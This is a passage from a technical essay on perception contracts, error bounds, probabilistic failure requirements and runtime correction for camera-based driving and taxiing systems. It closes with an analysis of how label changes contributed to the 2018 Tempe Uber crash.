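If the module satisfies conformance and the rest of the car satisfies correctness, a car that starts in R never leaves it. The module's first output lies in M(x), so the car's next state is also in R, and the same argument applies to every later state.

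The contract makes the proof easier because M replaces the camera and the network. Mitra and colleagues explain that engineers can then prove correctness with methods developed over decades for control systems without learned parts. But the tools that prove robustness can't prove conformance to the contract, because they relate outputs to images, while the contract relates outputs to the road.

### How wrong a lane estimate may be

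Suppose a car's offset from the lane centre, x, must stay between −1.5 and 1.5 metres, with positive values to the right. The controller receives the estimate y and steers so that the next offset is x − 0.5y. The next offset is safe if

−1.5 ≤ x − 0.5y ≤ 1.5

which is the same as

2x − 3 ≤ y ≤ 2x + 3

This range of outputs is M(x). Subtracting x gives the allowed range for the error, y − x, which runs from x − 3 to x + 3. An error of up to 3 − |x| metres is therefore safe in either direction. This limit is 3 metres at the centre and 1.5 metres at either edge.

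| True offset | Output | Error | Next offset | Allowed by the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2 m | +2 m | −1 m | yes |
| 1.5 m | 3.5 m | +2 m | −0.25 m | yes |
| 1.5 m | −0.5 m | −2 m | 1.75 m | no |

An estimate that is 2 metres off is very inaccurate, but at the centre of the lane it counts as correct because it meets the specification. At the right-hand edge, the direction of the error matters. An overestimate makes the car steer back too sharply, while an underestimate of the same size lets it leave the permitted zone.

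The simplest kind of contract sets the same error limit for every state. Here the limit would have to be 1.5 metres, so it would forbid the harmless 2-metre error at the centre. Mitra and colleagues report that single limits work when the surroundings change little but become too restrictive when the surroundings vary more. Researchers therefore also write contracts as logical formulas, decision trees or small neural networks, which can allow different errors in different states.

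Whether a contract rules out a bad estimator depends on its model of the car. In this example, an estimator that always outputs zero meets the contract everywhere, because the car never steers and the model includes nothing else that could change its offset. If the model includes wind that can move the car sideways by up to 0.2 metres at each step, the permitted outputs shrink to between 2x − 2.6 and 2x + 2.6. At an offset of 1.4 metres, the lowest permitted output is then 0.2 metres, so the estimator fails.

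With a badly designed controller, even an accurate output can break the contract. Suppose the controller overreacts and the next offset is x − 2.5y, where x is the true offset and y is the reported one. At an offset of 1.2 metres, an accurate report sends the car to −1.8 metres, which is unsafe, while a report of 0.6 metres sends it to −0.3. The contract therefore forbids the true value and permits half of it. Miao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the controller is safe when it knows the true state. An engineer who found such a case would repair the controller, but until then the outputs would work more like Springle's instructions than like reports. As in Millikan's account, the standard for an output comes from whatever uses it.

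A contract for a pedestrian detector can ignore some labelling disputes. If the controller brakes equally for pedestrians and cyclists, either label is acceptable for a woman pushing a bicycle, and "pedestrian" may be acceptable for a mannequin. It is unacceptable if the detector reports nothing when someone is within stopping distance. But a detector that always reports a pedestrian just ahead would also prevent collisions, because the car would never move. Engineers therefore need a second requirement, such as completing the journey in a reasonable time.

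### Fitting a contract to data

In the lane example, M(x) came from the controller and the safety limit alone, so an engineer could write it before anyone trained a network. Mitra and colleagues describe a study that derives such a requirement automatically for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The study's model omits the camera and the network and allows any estimate in any state. A program then computes the weakest condition on the sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe. Engineers can use this condition as a requirement for training or, later, as the basis of a monitor.

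Other researchers fit the contract to an existing network. They record pairs of true states and network outputs. Then, among the maps that satisfy correctness, they choose the one that covers the most pairs. A simulator supplies the true states easily, and an instrumented test site can supply them at greater cost. Researchers have used such contracts to verify lane keeping in simulated cars and farm robots, as well as automated landing and formation flight.

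If the network sometimes gives an output that would take the car out of R, no fitted map can both satisfy correctness and cover that output. The researchers then have to accept imperfect conformance, restrict the conditions, or change the network or the controller.

### Failure probabilities for a taxiing aircraft

Another option is to allow some dangerous outputs and calculate how often they lead to an accident. According to Mitra and colleagues, researchers have done this for aircraft that use a camera to steer along a taxiway. They begin with a confusion matrix, which records how often each true position receives each estimate. A simplified one might look like this:

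| True position | Estimate "left" | Estimate "centre" | Estimate "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left edge | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Centre | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Right edge | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

Suppose the controller moves the aircraft one position to the right when the estimate is "left", one position to the left when it is "right", and otherwise keeps it where it is. The aircraft then leaves the taxiway only if it is at one edge and the module reports the other. The aircraft spends about 2 per cent of its time at an edge, and the module reports the opposite edge in 1 per cent of those cases, so the probability of leaving is roughly 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 per step, or 2 per cent over 100 steps. For realistic models with many positions, a program called a probabilistic model checker does this calculation.

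Now suppose that every error at an edge is "centre", so the left-edge row is 0.95, 0.05 and 0. The module is as accurate as before, but in this model the aircraft never leaves the taxiway. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two modules, because it counts all wrong estimates equally.

The probabilities in the matrix are estimates. If the 0.01 comes from a single error in 100 images, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 0.054. At that rate, the probability of leaving the taxiway within 100 steps is about 10 per cent rather than 2 per cent. One of the taxiing studies therefore calculates confidence intervals as well as single values. The images must also represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. Another study, of a car approaching a pedestrian, uses separate matrices for different distances, because a detector that misses a pedestrian far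 away may still detect them in time.

The wording of a probabilistic requirement needs care too. Compare these two:

- With probability at least 0.99, if a pedestrian is ahead, the car brakes within a second.
- If a pedestrian is ahead, then with probability at least 0.99 the car brakes within a second.

If a pedestrian appears on only one trip in 200, a car that never brakes still satisfies the rule "if a pedestrian appears, the car brakes" on 99.5 per cent of trips, because on those trips there is nothing to brake for. The car can therefore meet a requirement that sets a probability for the whole rule, but it fails one that sets a probability of braking when a pedestrian appears. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, when they extended a NASA tool that translates restricted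 English into logic. They placed the probability after the condition, so that it applies only to the response.

### From a safety target to a single image

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts with a limit on accidents and derives how often a detector may miss a sign in one image. The detector is part of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. An earlier safety assessment classed a faulty warning as a minor failure because pilots also watch for signs. It set the limit for missed signs at 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, then halved it, partly because an average flight encounters two signs. Pai adopts the resulting limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 5,000 taxi operations.

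The system bases each decision on 12 images. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. Detection has to begin within 85 metres of the sign, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the images.

The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it fails after 7 or more misses. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the probability of failure is

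P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 0.1, this is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit, and it reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires at least 6 detections in 12 images and at most 0.1 misses per image. A detector can miss the sign in every tenth image and still be good enough for the aircraft.

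The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. Suppose low sun hides one sign in ten throughout the approach, and the network finds all the others in every image. The network still misses the sign in 10% of images, but the system now fails on one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent, but replies that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must test the finished system on realistic sequences. This is reasonable, but it means that engineers have to check the limit per taxi operation as well as the limit of 0.1 per image. To check the limit per operation by testing alone with 95 per cent confidence, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. Pai also admits that the requirements are too optimistic because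 they leave out false alarms.

### Correcting a module while the car drives

An engineer might hope to use a contract as an alarm that goes off whenever an output falls outside M(x). But the car would need the true state x to look up M(x), and if it knew x, it wouldn't need the perception module. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract. For an output y, they compute the set of states in which that output could have occurred:

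M⁻¹(y) = { x : y is in M(x) }

Suppose a module reports that the car in front is 20 metres away, and the reversed contract shows that the true distance could be anything from 14 to 23 metres. The correction gives the controller the riskiest of these distances, 14 metres, instead of 20.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe under two main assumptions: the module conforms to the contract, and any action that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the less risky ones. The second assumption is plausible for distance, since braking hard enough for 14 metres also prevents a collision at 23. It is less plausible for lane position. In the lane example, a controller that receives 1.5 metres moves the car 0.75 metres to the left, which is safe if the car really is at 1.5 metres but takes it to −1.75 if it is at −1. The assumption can therefore fail when the possible positions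 lie on both sides of the lane. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk measure by trial to make the assumption hold.

They tested the correction in a driving simulator on 54 scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. When the controllers received the true state, all 54 drives were safe. When they received the networks' estimates, only the 9 drives in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. On average, these 33 drives took 2.8 per cent longer than the same drives with perfect perception.

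In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the set that the correction computed. Miao and colleagues had trained another network to produce this set instead of deriving it from a proven contract. They trained it on about 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs from three hours of simulated driving. On test data, the set included the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The proof requires 100 per cent, so it probably doesn't apply to many of the 33 successful drives either, although those drives are evidence that the method often works.

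The failures also depended on the controller. Nine of the 12 occurred with the first controller, three with the second and none with the third, although all three used the same perception networks and correction. Missing states in the computed set may explain each failure, but not the difference between controllers. Perhaps the first controller steered the car into situations where the set was often wrong, or reacted more dangerously when it was wrong. Either way, a perception module that is adequate for one controller may not be adequate for another.

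### Listing the operating conditions

Someone has to decide which conditions e the contract covers. Engineers call this list the operational design domain, and it might include speeds, types of road, weather and lighting. Proving that a module conforms over the whole list would require checking every state in every condition, but researchers have only a sample. A module that conforms on all the recorded data could therefore still fail in an unrecorded combination of fog, glare and road shape.

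Mitra and colleagues describe a way to find environments in which a system is safe. Researchers start with a wide range of environments, build a contract for it and check both conditions. If either fails, they narrow the range and try again. For an automated landing system, this procedure produced ranges of sun angle and ambient light. Narrowing the range doesn't improve the network, and it helps only if the aircraft can recognise when it is outside the range. This may be difficult, as Taylor and colleagues found with fog.

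Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use an established formula to show where the conditions belong:

D, S ⊨ R

Here R stands for the requirements, not the set of safe states. The formula means that if the assumptions D about the surroundings are true and the machine meets its specification S, the requirements are satisfied. When a simulated car hits a pedestrian, engineers must first check whether D held. If it did, the machine or its specification is at fault; otherwise, the car was operating outside its intended conditions. Bennaceur and colleagues put extreme fog outside those conditions but counted failures at the simulator's 50 per cent fog setting against the system, because a car could plausibly meet such fog in use.

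Bennaceur and colleagues' experiments with a simulated braking system also show that a more accurate detector can still be inadequate for its task. The original detector often failed to recognise children with enough confidence, so the car hit them in every run of the failing scenarios. A larger detector had 17 per cent higher average precision, but at short range the car still braked too late. They attribute this to processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

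The researchers then changed the controller so that the car braked gently once the detector's confidence reached 30 per cent and fully once it exceeded 85 per cent. Without retraining, the share of runs in which the car hit a child fell from 100 per cent to 8 per cent (2 of 25 runs). Such a rule works well only if the confidence values are reasonably calibrated, and a low threshold can make the car brake unnecessarily. Improving perception also helped when it targeted the right weakness. After further training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians, the car hit no children in the previously failing scenarios in normal weather.

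### Changing labels in Tempe

In the 2018 Tempe crash, the car's software detected a woman pushing her bicycle across the road early enough for the car to stop. The NTSB, the US agency that investigated the crash, reconstructed how the software then labelled her and predicted her path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
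| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software tracked the woman's location until the crash, but it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. It based its predictions partly on an object's label and partly on its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. It discarded the earlier positions whenever the label changed, so each new label removed the evidence that she was moving sideways.

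A contract that covered only the woman's position might therefore have been satisfied throughout. To avoid hitting her, the software had to predict whether she would be in the car's lane when it arrived. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and its software limited how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits it needed roughly 42 metres to stop, so a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been early enough. At that moment the software labelled her "bicycle", which was at least partly right, but predicted that she would stay in the adjacent lane.

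Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. But the new software also classified her correctly as a pedestrian and allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so the simulation doesn't show whether keeping her earlier positions would alone have prevented the crash.

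The controller also contributed to the crash. When the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was concerned about false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The car's original Volvo emergency-braking system was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. It would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but it suggests that even a late detection could have been adequate with a different controller.

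The crash happened within Uber's listed operating conditions. According to the NTSB, these limited the car to 45 miles per hour and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed driving at night. They did not restrict the car to places where people cross only at crosswalks, although the software's design made no allowance for people crossing elsewhere. Uber's test operators told the investigators that they routinely encountered people doing so. If engineers had proved that the car satisfied a contract that assumed pedestrians use crosswalks, the proof could have been valid, but it would not have applied to the woman in Tempe.
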